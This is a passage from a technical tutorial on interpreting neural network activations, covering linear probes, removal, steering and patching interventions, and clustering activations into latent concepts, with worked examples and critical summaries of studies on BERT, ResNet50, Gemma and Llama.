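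ResNet50's activations keep a coarse map of the image, so a linear probe's score is a sum of contributions from different regions. The second measure, the segmentation score, is the share of the positive contributions that come from inside the object's outline. Since an object may fill as little as 1% of the image, the segmentation score is mainly useful for comparing probes.

The third, augmentation robustness, tests whether the probe's score stays the same when someone flips the image, removes its colour, adds noise or replaces the background. If $\Delta z$ is the resulting change in the activation, the measure is

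$$R = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{|v \cdot \Delta z|}{\|\Delta z\|}.$$

Every probe scored above 0.9, but a random direction would score above 0.99 without detecting anything. At this layer, an activation has about 100,000 coordinates for an image of the usual size, and a random direction in such a space is almost perpendicular to any given change.

The first two measures separate the probes more clearly:

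| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Trained on object outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Logistic regression, shared weights | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Difference of means, shared weights | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 |
| Trained on object outlines, shared weights | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

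A probe with shared weights uses the same weights at every position in the image, so a wheel counts equally on the left and on the right. Sharing weights is easy, needs no extra data, and raised both kinds of accuracy for all three methods. Training on object outlines gave the best hard accuracy and segmentation scores, but someone must draw the outlines, and the method works only for concepts that have a location. Averaging the outline and logistic directions, with shared weights, kept the accuracy at 0.848 and raised the hard accuracy to 0.586.

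The best hard accuracy was only 61%, so none of these probes came close to isolating its object. More training images helped logistic regression but not the difference of means, because a few counterexamples barely change an average. Some confounders were also hard to guess. For example, many probes for "building" relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there suggests that the photo was taken outdoors.

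These imperfect directions still had roughly the expected effect on the network. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested whether a small step along the "dog" direction would raise ResNet50's scores for individual dog breeds. With every probing method, the step raised those scores about 70% of the time, while it raised the scores for most unrelated classes about 50% of the time. Passing a causal test therefore does not show that a direction is free of confounders.

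### Removing, adding and patching

Researchers mostly use three kinds of intervention. Let $h$ be an activation and $u$ a concept direction of length 1.

Removing the direction $u$ subtracts the part of the activation $h$ that lies along it, $h' = h - (u \cdot h)u$. A linear probe that uses $u$ then gives every input the same score. If this makes the model's output worse, and by more than removing other directions does, the model was probably using something that lies along $u$.

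Addition, usually called steering, changes the activation $h$ to $h' = h + \alpha u$, where $u$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the output moves towards the concept, the later layers respond to the direction. They may still not rely on it in ordinary use, because steering can change the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

Patching copies part of one run into another. A researcher could replace the activation at the last word of "The key on the table" with the one from "The keys on the table". If the model's next word changes from "is" to "are", the difference between the two activations must matter for the verb. To test a single direction, the researcher copies only the component along $u$:

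$$h'_B = h_B + (u \cdot h_A - u \cdot h_B)\,u.$$

The result of any of these depends on how good the direction is. In the six invented sentences from before, the first coordinate mostly tracks topic and the second tracks number. Suppose the model chooses "are" when the second coordinate is positive and "is" when it is negative, which gets all six right. Removing the difference-of-means direction, (4, 4), which mixed number with topic, turns $(a, b)$ into $\left(\frac{a-b}{2}, \frac{b-a}{2}\right)$.

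| Opening | Before | After | Verb after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys on the table | (5, 2) | (1.5, −1.5) | is |
| The cups on the shelf | (4, 3) | (0.5, −0.5) | is |
| The key on the table | (1, −2) | (1.5, −1.5) | is |
| The judges in the court | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | are |
| The judge in the court | (−3, −1) | (−1, 1) | are |
| The lawyer in the court | (−4, −3) | (−0.5, 0.5) | are |

The model now gets only two of the six right. Its verb now depends on the topic, with "is" for every household sentence and "are" for every courtroom one, so the large drop does not prove that the removal took away the number information and nothing else. Removing the direction (0, 1) would have set the second coordinate to zero and made "is" and "are" equally likely.

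### Removing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned removal into a systematic test of whether a model uses what a probe can find. They studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. To remove a property such as part of speech, they trained a linear probe for it, projected out the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until the probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before the removal, it did so about 94% of the time.

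| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes on BERT's last layer found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. When the input included the word BERT had to predict, removing this information did not hurt its predictions, so BERT apparently did not use it in that setting. When the researchers masked the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase-start information lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and removing phrase-end information lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 for removing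 random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when the word is masked.

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found almost no correlation (0.085) between a probe's accuracy on a property and the damage from removing that property. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a good probe score does not imply that the model uses the property.

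A later replication shows why the column for random directions is essential. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment, and the same procedure removed more directions than it had originally. For two of three properties, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones, so the test gives no evidence that BERT uses those two properties.

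But this control was almost certain to fail. BERT's activations have 768 coordinates, and for grammatical relations, one of the two properties, the procedure called for removing 779 directions. That many random directions span the whole space, so the control deleted everything. For the other property, the 45 parts of speech, it removed 765 directions and left three. The failed control is evidence that the removal method was far too destructive, but it doesn't show whether BERT uses the information.

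Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried a gentler method, which removes one direction per category, running from the average of all other categories to the average of that category. After the method removed 45 directions, probes did little better than always guessing the most common part of speech. BERT's word accuracy fell from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. With LEACE, which provably removes all linearly decodable information about a concept, accuracy fell to a similar level, 71.0%. So BERT does use parts of speech, but most of the original 82-point drop probably came from damage to other information.

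In a second control for such damage, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final stage. For the 45 parts of speech, this restored accuracy to 92.7%, which suggests that the missing labels could account for the loss. For grammatical relations, accuracy reached only 73.8%, so the removal must have destroyed other information too. This test can miss unrelated damage because the model can learn to compensate for it during retraining.

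### When behaviour and probes disagree

Researchers can also compare a probe's results with the model's behavior, without changing any activations. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues did this for an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They probed for patterns that human players learn. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps all the information but destroys the patterns. They also set up positions that the program could win only by using a pattern correctly. By the end of training, probes could detect the useful patterns and the program could win with them.

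The exception was "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them. Probes detected these less well, and the program still played in them in 25% of the tests. The program may have had no reason to avoid them, because a wasted move makes no difference once the game is decided.

For most patterns, the program's play started to improve before the probes did. Lovering and colleagues think that the search found the right moves first and the network learned the patterns from the search. So early on, the program's good moves can't have depended much on what the probes could read. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a mistake in recognizing a pattern leads to a mistake in using it.

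The mismatch is larger for unanswerable questions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In a set of 3,369 questions, 1,031 had no knowable answer, for example because they asked about the future. By layer 15, a linear probe could separate these from the answerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of its accuracy on each kind). Yet the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 27.4% of the answerable ones. On average, the unanswerable questions it answered lay slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end of the probe's direction than the ones it declined.

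The model may have information about which questions have no answer but not use it when replying. This could happen if post-training trained the model to give any answer rather than none, and so changed how it uses information it still has. But most of the doubts about probes apply here. The answerable questions came from existing quiz datasets and the unanswerable ones did not, so the probe may detect a difference in style. Many of the unanswerable questions were subjective or hypothetical, and replying to those is not necessarily a mistake. A small language model decided which replies counted as abstentions, and a person checked only 15 of its decisions. The comparison also did not test whether changing the activations changes the replies. One could add the "unanswerable" direction to the activations for ordinary questions and see whether the model declines more of them than when a random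 vector of the same length is added.

### Features behind the probe and behind the next word

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues intervened on the features that feed a probe. They used a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to reproduce what a model's MLP layers compute as a sum of a few features. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed most to a probe's score and which contributed most to the model's next token. They then removed the features that were top contributors to only the probe's score, only the next token, or both.

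In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the toxicity probe's average score before any removal was 102.5, and the truthfulness probe's was 41.9.

| Features removed | Toxicity: probe score | Toxicity: next token changed | Truthfulness: probe score | Truthfulness: next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only behind the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only behind the next token | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
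| Behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and choosing a word are separate computations, though they are less separate for truthfulness. For example, a model can represent a quotation as toxic and still continue with a harmless word such as "removed".

Some of this separation follows inevitably from the method. Features are on the probe-only list because the tracing rated them unimportant for the next token, so removing them would be expected to leave the token unchanged in many cases. The most informative number in the first row may therefore be the 25% for truthfulness, because removing these features still changed the next token in a quarter of the prompts.

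The last row also suggests more overlap than the conclusion does. For toxicity, removing the shared features (about 166 per prompt) lowered the probe's score slightly more than removing the probe-only features (about 190) did, and it changed 38% of the tokens. The experiment did not test removing the same number of random features, so it is unclear how many tokens would have changed anyway. It also measured only the effect on the next token, and a toxic quotation might influence the reply much later.

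The pattern for toxicity was similar in a second model, Llama-3.2-1B. That model's truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate, so there was little representation to test.

### Where steering works

Palit and colleagues removed features, but many people want to steer a model, which means adding a concept direction to change what it writes. A probe's accuracy at a layer is a poor guide to whether steering will work there. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, a trained linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

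The study's output-matrix score predicted steering effects much better. It measures how often the right word already ranks first when the model's final step is applied to an earlier layer's activations. Across 24 concepts, each with two possible values, the highest score at any layer correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. In one demonstration, the researcher added the direction for "Paris" to the model's activations on prompts about London. When it was added at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, where the score was 0.20, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Adding it at layer 13, where the score was zero, had no effect.

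The study sorts concepts into three groups. If even a nonlinear probe fails, the concept is absent and no method can steer it. If the nonlinear probe succeeds but the output-matrix score is low, the concept is present in a form that simple steering cannot use. If the output-matrix score is high, simple steering works. The study calls the middle group nonlinearly encoded, but the 93% result suggests that these concepts merely lie along directions that the output matrix doesn't use.

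Some of the correlation comes from concepts for which both numbers are close to zero. Among concepts with a score above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, but at least 0.84 in larger ones. There are also exceptions, such as gender, which had a score of 0.50 even though steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. The study's explanation is that "she" already had a probability of about 0.4, but that still leaves plenty of room for an increase.

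In the last layers, adding a vector that the final step decodes as "Paris" makes "Paris" more likely almost by simple arithmetic. This is useful for controlling a model, but it is weak evidence that the model normally reaches its answers through that direction. Interventions sometimes work in early layers too. Engels and colleagues' interventions on weekdays did, probably because later layers still had to process the day.

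### Activations outside the normal range

Every intervention relies on the assumption that the model treats the altered activation as it would treat a natural one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this assumption often fails. For example, if the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc, even though both original points were natural. Grant and colleagues prove that some patches will leave the natural region for almost any shape it could have. They also tested three common methods, including adding a difference of means, and each produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ among themselves.

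This is harmless if the unnatural part $v$ of the change satisfies $Wv = 0$, where $W$ is the next layer's weight matrix, because then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and the layer computes the same result as before. But the change can also switch on parts of the network that normally do nothing. In the disc example, a neuron that computes $\max(0,\, x + y - 1.5)$ always outputs 0 on natural activations, because $x + y$ is never more than 1.41. At (1, 1) it outputs 0.5. If this output makes the word "are" more likely, the patch will produce the predicted word by a route that the model never uses, and the researcher will take this as confirmation. The neuron could also change some behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure.

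Strong interventions are more likely to push activations away from natural ones, and Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply a feature by up to 15. A random vector of the same length is a useful comparison, because it should disturb the model about as much without carrying the concept. Researchers can also check whether a smaller step has a proportionally smaller effect, and whether the intervention changes the output on unrelated prompts. Grant and colleagues added a penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, patching with the penalty predicted the model's behaviour as accurately as patching without it.

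A null result also needs a control. Intervening on a direction may have no effect because the model holds the same information in two places and only one copy was removed, or because the step was too small. The researcher can check by patching in the whole activation from the other run at the same layer and position. If that doesn't change "is" to "are" either, the layer or position is probably wrong, and the null result there isn't evidence against the direction. If patching the whole activation changes the verb but intervening on the direction doesn't, the model is probably getting the subject's number from something else in the activation.

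## Clustering activations and matching the clusters to human categories

Probes need human labels from the start, whereas clustering uses them only after grouping the activations. The groups, called latent concepts, can reveal distinctions that nobody thought to label, but the results depend on the algorithm, the number of groups it must produce and the rule for what counts as a match between a group and a human category.

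### Merging from the bottom up

Much of the work on language models has used agglomerative clustering. Every activation starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm merges two clusters at a time until $K$ remain. Under Ward's criterion, it always chooses the merge that adds the least to the total squared distance between the activations and the centres of their clusters. Merging clusters $A$ and $B$, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ members and averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, adds

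$$\Delta = \frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B}\,\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2.$$

Suppose that six tokens have activations with a single coordinate. The values are invented.

| Token | Activation |
|---|---|
| "9.6" in "9.6 percent" | 0 |
| "2.4" in "2.4 percent" | 1 |
| "9.6" in "9.6 billion euros" | 4 |
| "2.4" in "2.4 million dollars" | 6 |
| "Sweden" | 14 |
| "Swedish" | 17 |

The cheapest merge joins the two percentages and adds 0.5. The next joins the two amounts of money (2), and the one after that joins "Sweden" and "Swedish" (4.5). Joining the two pairs of numbers adds 20.25, and the final merge adds 216.75. The concepts depend on where the algorithm stops:

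- With $K = 4$, they are percentages, amounts of money, "Sweden" and "Swedish".
- With $K = 3$, they are percentages, amounts of money and words about Sweden.
- With $K = 2$, they are numbers and words about Sweden.

These groups are modelled on real ones. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) found separate clusters for percentages and amounts of money, which would have merged with each other next. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) describes a cluster that mixes words such as "Swedish" and "Sweden". In the 2022 study, people judged that 142 of 187 clusters still made sense when combined with the clusters most closely related to them. Several values of $K$ can therefore give sensible concepts for the same activations.

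In the example, the jump from 20.25 to 216.75 suggests stopping at two clusters. Real activations rarely give such a clear signal. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) found no such jump, and another standard method gave just 10 as the best number of clusters. They tried values from 200 to 1,600 and chose 1,000 as a compromise between many tiny clusters and a few huge ones.

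The main practical problem is memory, because the algorithm stores the distance between every pair of activations. With 200,000 activations, there are 20 billion pairs, which took about 400 GB, and doubling the number of activations quadruples the number of pairs. Dalvi and colleagues therefore clustered only about 210,000 tokens. To reach that number, they dropped function words such as "the" and every word that appeared more than ten times in their sample, so their concepts don't cover the most common English words.

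### K-means

K-means avoids the pairwise distances:

1. Choose $K$ starting centres.
2. Assign each activation to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its activations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

On the six tokens with $K = 2$ and starting centres at 0 and 1, the first centre gets only the token at 0. The other five tokens average 8.4, so the second centre moves there and the boundary moves to 4.2. The tokens at 1 and 4 then join the first group, and the token at 6 joins it in the next round. The algorithm stops with the numbers in one group and the words about Sweden in the other, the same split that Ward's criterion gives.

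K-means tries to minimize the same total squared distance as Ward's criterion, but it can stop before finding the smallest total. With $K = 3$ and starting centres at 4, 14 and 17, all four numbers go to the first centre, which moves to 2.75, and the groups then stop changing. The three concepts are the numbers, "Sweden" alone and "Swedish" alone. Their total squared distance is 22.75, compared with 7 for the three groups from Ward's criterion. Researchers usually run K-means from several starting points and keep the best result.

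In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) measured how much computation it takes to cluster activations from BERT. They also tested a compromise, the Leaders algorithm, which combines tokens that lie very close together and then applies agglomerative clustering to the reduced set.

| Algorithm | Tokens | Processor time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
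| Agglomerative | 245,000 | 13.8 hours | 450 GB |
| Leaders | 906,000 | 14.2 hours | 421 GB |
| K-means | 906,000 | 9.0 hours | 14 GB |

### A learned codebook

Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, find the groups by training a small model on the activations. It contains a codebook, which is a list of 400 vectors. Training repeats these steps on small batches of tokens:

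1. An encoder, which is a small neural network, turns each activation $h$ into a vector $z$.
2. The codebook vector $e$ nearest to $z$ takes its place.
3. A decoder tries to reconstruct $h$ from $e$ alone, which gives $\hat{h}$.
4. The encoder and decoder change to reduce $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + 0.25\,\|z - e\|^2$. The second term keeps the encoded activations close to their codebook vectors.
5. Each codebook vector moves slightly towards the average of the encoded activations assigned to it. Vectors that go unused for 100 steps restart at encoded activations that the codebook fits badly.

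After training, all tokens that share a codebook vector form one latent concept. The method is closely related to K-means, since steps 2 and 5 alone would amount to K-means on small batches.

On 500,000 tokens from a Qwen model, the codebook took about 9 minutes and 2.5 GB of memory, while K-means took 7 minutes and 17.5 GB. Agglomerative clustering took 3.5 hours on 100,000 tokens, needed 229 GB for 200,000, and failed on larger sets. The codebook used less memory than K-means probably mostly because it processed the tokens in small batches, which K-means can also do.

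### Leaving tokens out

The methods so far put every token in a group, even if it lies far from all the others. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) used a method that can leave tokens unassigned. They clustered the activations of 100,000 tokens of English Wikipedia text at each layer in two stages.

The first stage, UMAP, links each activation to its 30 nearest neighbours and then arranges the points in 50 dimensions so that linked points stay close together. The second stage, HDBSCAN, finds dense regions. It measures each point's distance to its 50th-nearest neighbour, and treats any two points as at least as far apart as the larger of their two distances. This pushes isolated points away from everything else. It then connects all the points and cuts the connections from longest to shortest, which splits the data into smaller and smaller pieces. Pieces with at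 least 50 points can become clusters, and points that break off in smaller pieces count as noise. The researcher doesn't choose the number of clusters, $K$, but the minimum size of 50 influences it.

Across nine model checkpoints, HDBSCAN's median coverage, the share of tokens it assigned to a cluster, was 44.7%. Coverage fell from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in later ones. The unassigned tokens may lie between groups, or they may belong to concepts that appear fewer than 50 times in the sample, as many topics in 5,000 sentences would. K-means always covers 100% because it assigns every token to a cluster. HDBSCAN also requires a lot of computation, which limited the study to about 100,000 tokens per layer.

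### When a cluster matches a category

Sajjad and colleagues called their framework ConceptX. It labels every token automatically with human categories, such as parts of speech, and then checks the overlap between each cluster and each category. A cluster $c$ matches a category $z$ if

$$\frac{|c \cap z|}{J} \geq 0.9,$$

where $|c \cap z|$ is the number of words they share. The meaning of the rule depends on $J$. If $J$ is the size of the cluster, 90% of the cluster has to fit inside the category. If $J$ is the size of the category, the cluster has to cover 90% of the category.

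A cluster might contain ten words: Swedish, Danish, French, Polish, Greek, Irish, Dutch, Turkish, Finnish and Sweden. Nine of them are adjectives, so dividing by the size of the cluster gives 9/10, which is just enough for a match with "adjective". If "Finland" replaced "Finnish", the result would be 8/10 and there would be no match. If the data contain 2,000 different adjectives, dividing by the size of the category instead gives 9/2,000, or 0.45%, which is far too low for a match.

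The published version of the paper defines $J$ as the number of words in the human category, so the printed formula requires a cluster to contain 90% of the category's words. This is almost certainly a slip, and $J$ should be the number of words in the cluster. The paper's appendix says that a cluster containing only "good" and "great" would match "adjective" because more than 90% of the words in the cluster are adjectives. The results also make sense only if the threshold applies to the cluster's words. With 25,000 different words, ten occurrences of each and 1,000 clusters, the average cluster has 250 tokens, far too few to cover 90% of all nouns. Yet for one model, about a quarter of the clusters matched a part of speech. The earlier study by Dalvi and colleagues also required 90% of a cluster's tokens to have the label.

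A match therefore means that a cluster is pure, but the cluster may contain only a small part of the category. Two hundred clusters could all match "noun" even if each contained only a small share of the nouns. Small clusters can also be pure by chance. If half of all tokens are nouns, a random pair of tokens has a 25% chance of being all nouns, while a random group of ten has about a 1% chance of being at least 90% nouns. Some later studies ignore clusters with five or fewer different words.

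### What ConceptX found

Sajjad and colleagues applied this rule to seven 12-layer language models, using 1,000 clusters per layer. The categories included letter sequences, capitalization, parts of speech, types of meaning, positions in a phrase, and groups of words from two existing dictionaries. A cluster counted if it matched any of these categories. In a second version, they merged fine-grained tags, such as those for past and present tense, into coarser ones.

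| Model | Clusters matched | With coarser tags |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| BERT (cased) | 47.2% | 61.5% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 62.9% |
| BERT (uncased) | 50.4% | 63.6% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 64.0% |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0% | 77.7% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 72.4% | 81.0% |

The two multilingual models have the highest overall percentage of clusters that match human categories. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that training on many languages teaches a model more about language. They also point out that multilingual models cut words into shorter fragments, so many of their clusters, especially in the lower layers, consist of words that share a few letters. As many as 48% of clusters matched a letter sequence. The overall percentage is therefore a poor way to compare how much grammar the models represent.

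Groups based on spelling and dictionary meaning were most common in the lower layers, and grammatical groups were most common around layers 8 to 10. No kind of category dominated the last layers. The mix of categories changed much less with depth in ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer. These trends held with 600 clusters instead of 1,000 and with a different sample of words.

Specht and colleagues used a language model to label clusters in newer models and found a somewhat similar progression. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the share of purely syntactic clusters stayed fairly high for the first half to two thirds of the layers, then fell as clusters that mixed syntax and meaning became more common. Their "syntactic" label may not mean the same thing as ConceptX's grammatical tags, and these shares exclude the unassigned tokens.

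A match can also give the wrong impression of why words were clustered together. Between 7% and 11% of ConceptX clusters matched a capitalization category, but more than 98% of those clusters consisted of names of people, places and other entities. The words are capitalized because they are names. The overlap rule can't detect this confounder because both labels fit the same words.

### Alignment and coverage

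Hawasly and colleagues wanted to compare clustering algorithms, and for that purpose counting matched clusters is not enough. An algorithm could score 100% by producing nothing but clusters of nouns. They therefore use two measures:

- Alignment is the share of clusters that fit inside some human category.
- Coverage is the share of human categories that have at least one cluster fitting inside them. (Specht and colleagues use the same word for the share of tokens in a cluster.)

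Both use the same test, $|c \cap z| / |c| \geq 0.95$, with the size of the cluster as the denominator. The overall score is the average of the two. The six tokens from earlier show how it behaves, with "number", "proper noun" and "adjective" as the human categories and no minimum cluster size:

| Clusters | Alignment | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token alone | 6/6 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| Percentages; money; "Sweden"; "Swedish" | 4/4 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
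| Percentages; money; words about Sweden | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Numbers; "Sweden"; "Swedish" | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| Numbers; words about Sweden | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.42 |

Putting every token in its own cluster gets a perfect score, so Hawasly and colleagues count only clusters with more than five different words. The third and fourth rows both have three clusters. In the fourth, K-means stopped at a local optimum that fits the activations much worse, but the score is twice as high because the clusters happen to align with the parts of speech. The score measures how well the clusters agree with a chosen set of human categories, not how well they describe the activations.

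To make that agreement a reasonable goal, Hawasly and colleagues used models with further training to output the human categories themselves. For parts of speech in the last layer of BERT, they found:

| Algorithm | Tokens | Alignment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% |
| K-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% |

K-means did at least as well on the same data, and it could also handle the full dataset, which improved its results further. But we can't infer much about ordinary language models from these percentages. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) found that at most 23% of clusters in a layer of ordinary BERT matched a part of speech, compared with close to 84% after training on part-of-speech tagging.

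In Llama-2-7B, which had no such training, alignment at layer 20 was 27.5% and coverage was 55.6%. When Hawasly and colleagues removed very rare and very common words, which halved the data, coverage fell to 28.9%. They attribute the drop to the smaller dataset. Another possible reason is that the filter removed the words needed to cover some parts of speech, such as determiners, which consist almost entirely of very common words.

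### Programming languages

The match is much closer for models of computer code. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) ran K-means with 350 clusters on about 310,000 tokens and compared the clusters with labels from a code parser. In the last layer of CodeBERT, 328 of the 350 clusters (94%) fitted a syntactic category at the 90% threshold, and 314 still did at 95%. Only half of the categories had a cluster of their own (50% coverage).

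In code, the token itself often determines its category, so the high alignment does not necessarily mean that CodeBERT represents syntax better than language models represent grammar. For example, "public" in Java is an access modifier wherever it appears as a keyword, so a cluster that only collects copies of "public" will match a syntactic category. Tokens such as "<" are a better test, because "<" can compare two numbers, introduce a type or form part of a PHP opening tag.

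### Giving clusters names

The overlap rule can find only categories that someone has already listed. Dalvi and colleagues instead had three people look at 279 clusters of words from BERT's last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. The annotators found 243 of the clusters (87.1%) meaningful and gave them 174 different labels. By comparison, only about 30% of the layer's 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech, and no other standard set of categories did better.

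Much of the difference is real, because the annotators could use labels such as "places in Germany". But people are also good at finding something in common among any group of words. The annotators' agreement with one another was substantial (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Mixing in random groups of words would show how often annotators call a meaningless group meaningful.

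Manual labelling is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models for it. Sharma and colleagues had computer science students label 500 clusters, then had GPT-4o label the same clusters. With the final prompt, 95.8% of GPT-4o's labels were acceptable. Its syntactic label was better than the human one for 38.4% of clusters, and its semantic tags were better for 83.2%.

These results are encouraging for routine labelling, but they rest on the judgement of a single expert. The expert could also answer "same", so 38.4% doesn't mean the students won the other 61.6%. For the semantic tags, GPT-4o was supposed to win only if it had at least three very good tags, which may have favoured whoever supplied more of them. Context also made a large difference. When the prompt contained only the tokens, GPT-4o mistook a "<" that marked a type for an opening bracket.

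A stricter test of a label would be to give it to someone who hasn't seen the cluster and ask them which new tokens belong in it. Labels that only sound plausible would fail this test, as would labels that are too broad, such as "number" for a cluster of percentages.

### Whether removing a concept changes the output

A well-named cluster may still play no part in what the model does. Yu and colleagues tested this by removal. For each text in a classification task, they found the latent concept of the activation that the model uses for its decision, removed the direction of that concept's average vector and measured how much the model's confidence changed. They compared the codebook with K-means and agglomerative clustering on three tasks: film reviews, toxic comments and news topics. Averaged over the tasks, the changes were:

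| Method | RoBERTa | BERT | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook | 0.562 | 0.574 | 0.070 | 0.151 | 0.339 |
| Agglomerative | 0.562 | 0.577 | 0.049 | 0.142 | 0.333 |
| K-means | 0.567 | 0.498 | 0.028 | 0.141 | 0.308 |

The codebook has the largest average change and comes first in 7 of the 12 combinations of task and model, but its lead is small. K-means trails mainly because of one poor result, for BERT on news topics. Without that combination, the averages are 0.302, 0.295 and 0.291.

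The methods also have little room to differ on RoBERTa and BERT. A model that goes from near certainty to guessing loses about 0.75 in confidence on the news task, which has four classes, and about 0.5 when there are two classes. Nearly all the results for these two models are close to those values, whichever method found the concept. The codebook's advantage is clearest in Llama, where all the changes are small.

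The codebook's concept vectors are averages of encoded activations, but the removal takes place in the original activations. The test therefore also depends on the encoder leaving directions roughly unchanged.

Removing a concept can have a large effect on a probe without erasing the concept. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, trained a related codebook that predicts a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's. When they removed its concepts from RoBERTa's activations for film reviews, the accuracy of a sentiment probe fell to 5.9%. A probe with no information about sentiment would get about half of the reviews right. This probe got almost all of them wrong, which means that the activations still contain the information and that the removal must have pushed most of them across the probe's boundary.

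That codebook had the strongest effect in five of the 12 combinations of three tasks and four models. Agglomerative clustering had the strongest effect in three, a codebook for a single layer in two, and sparse autoencoders in two. In a separate test, people who saw the codebook's concepts could tell what the model had predicted 78% of the time, compared with 54% for clustering.

### Clusters that match nothing

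In ConceptX, between 27.6% and 56.4% of clusters matched no human category. Researchers sometimes present such clusters as new concepts the model has learned, but the clusters could also be mixtures of familiar categories or artefacts of the clustering algorithm.

Many of the new concepts are familiar to people but missing from the list of categories. For example, Dalvi and colleagues found that BERT separates animals into those that live on land, live in the sea or fly, a distinction that a list of parts of speech doesn't include. Other clusters suggest bias. One grouped "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny" with "mothers" and "aunt", and it included "housekeeping" from a sentence about welfare staff that didn't mention anyone's gender. This cluster is evidence that BERT's activations associate these jobs with women, but a removal test would be needed to show that the association affects its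 output.

Clusters that mix categories are also common. The cluster with "Sweden" and "Swedish" fails the 90% rule for both nouns and adjectives, although its topic is obvious. Another cluster contained past, present and "-ing" forms of verbs with related meanings. Using combinations of up to three part-of-speech tags, Sajjad and colleagues could explain 38% of clusters for BERT (cased) and 65% for XLM-RoBERTa, including clusters that needed only one tag. They conclude that such combinations explain a majority of clusters, but in their figures this is true only of the two multilingual models. Each added tag also makes the test easier to pass, because a few common tags cover a large share of all words.

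Most of these algorithms produce exactly $K$ groups even if the activations form none, which creates artefacts. Suppose that twelve tokens have activations 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12, perhaps because the model represents the size of a number along a line. K-means with $K = 2$ cuts this line between 6 and 7, and with $K = 3$ it cuts between 4 and 5 and between 8 and 9. The activations are evenly spaced, so none of these groups is a natural unit, though a linear probe could read the size perfectly. People might still describe the two groups from $K = 2$ as "small numbers" and "large numbers".

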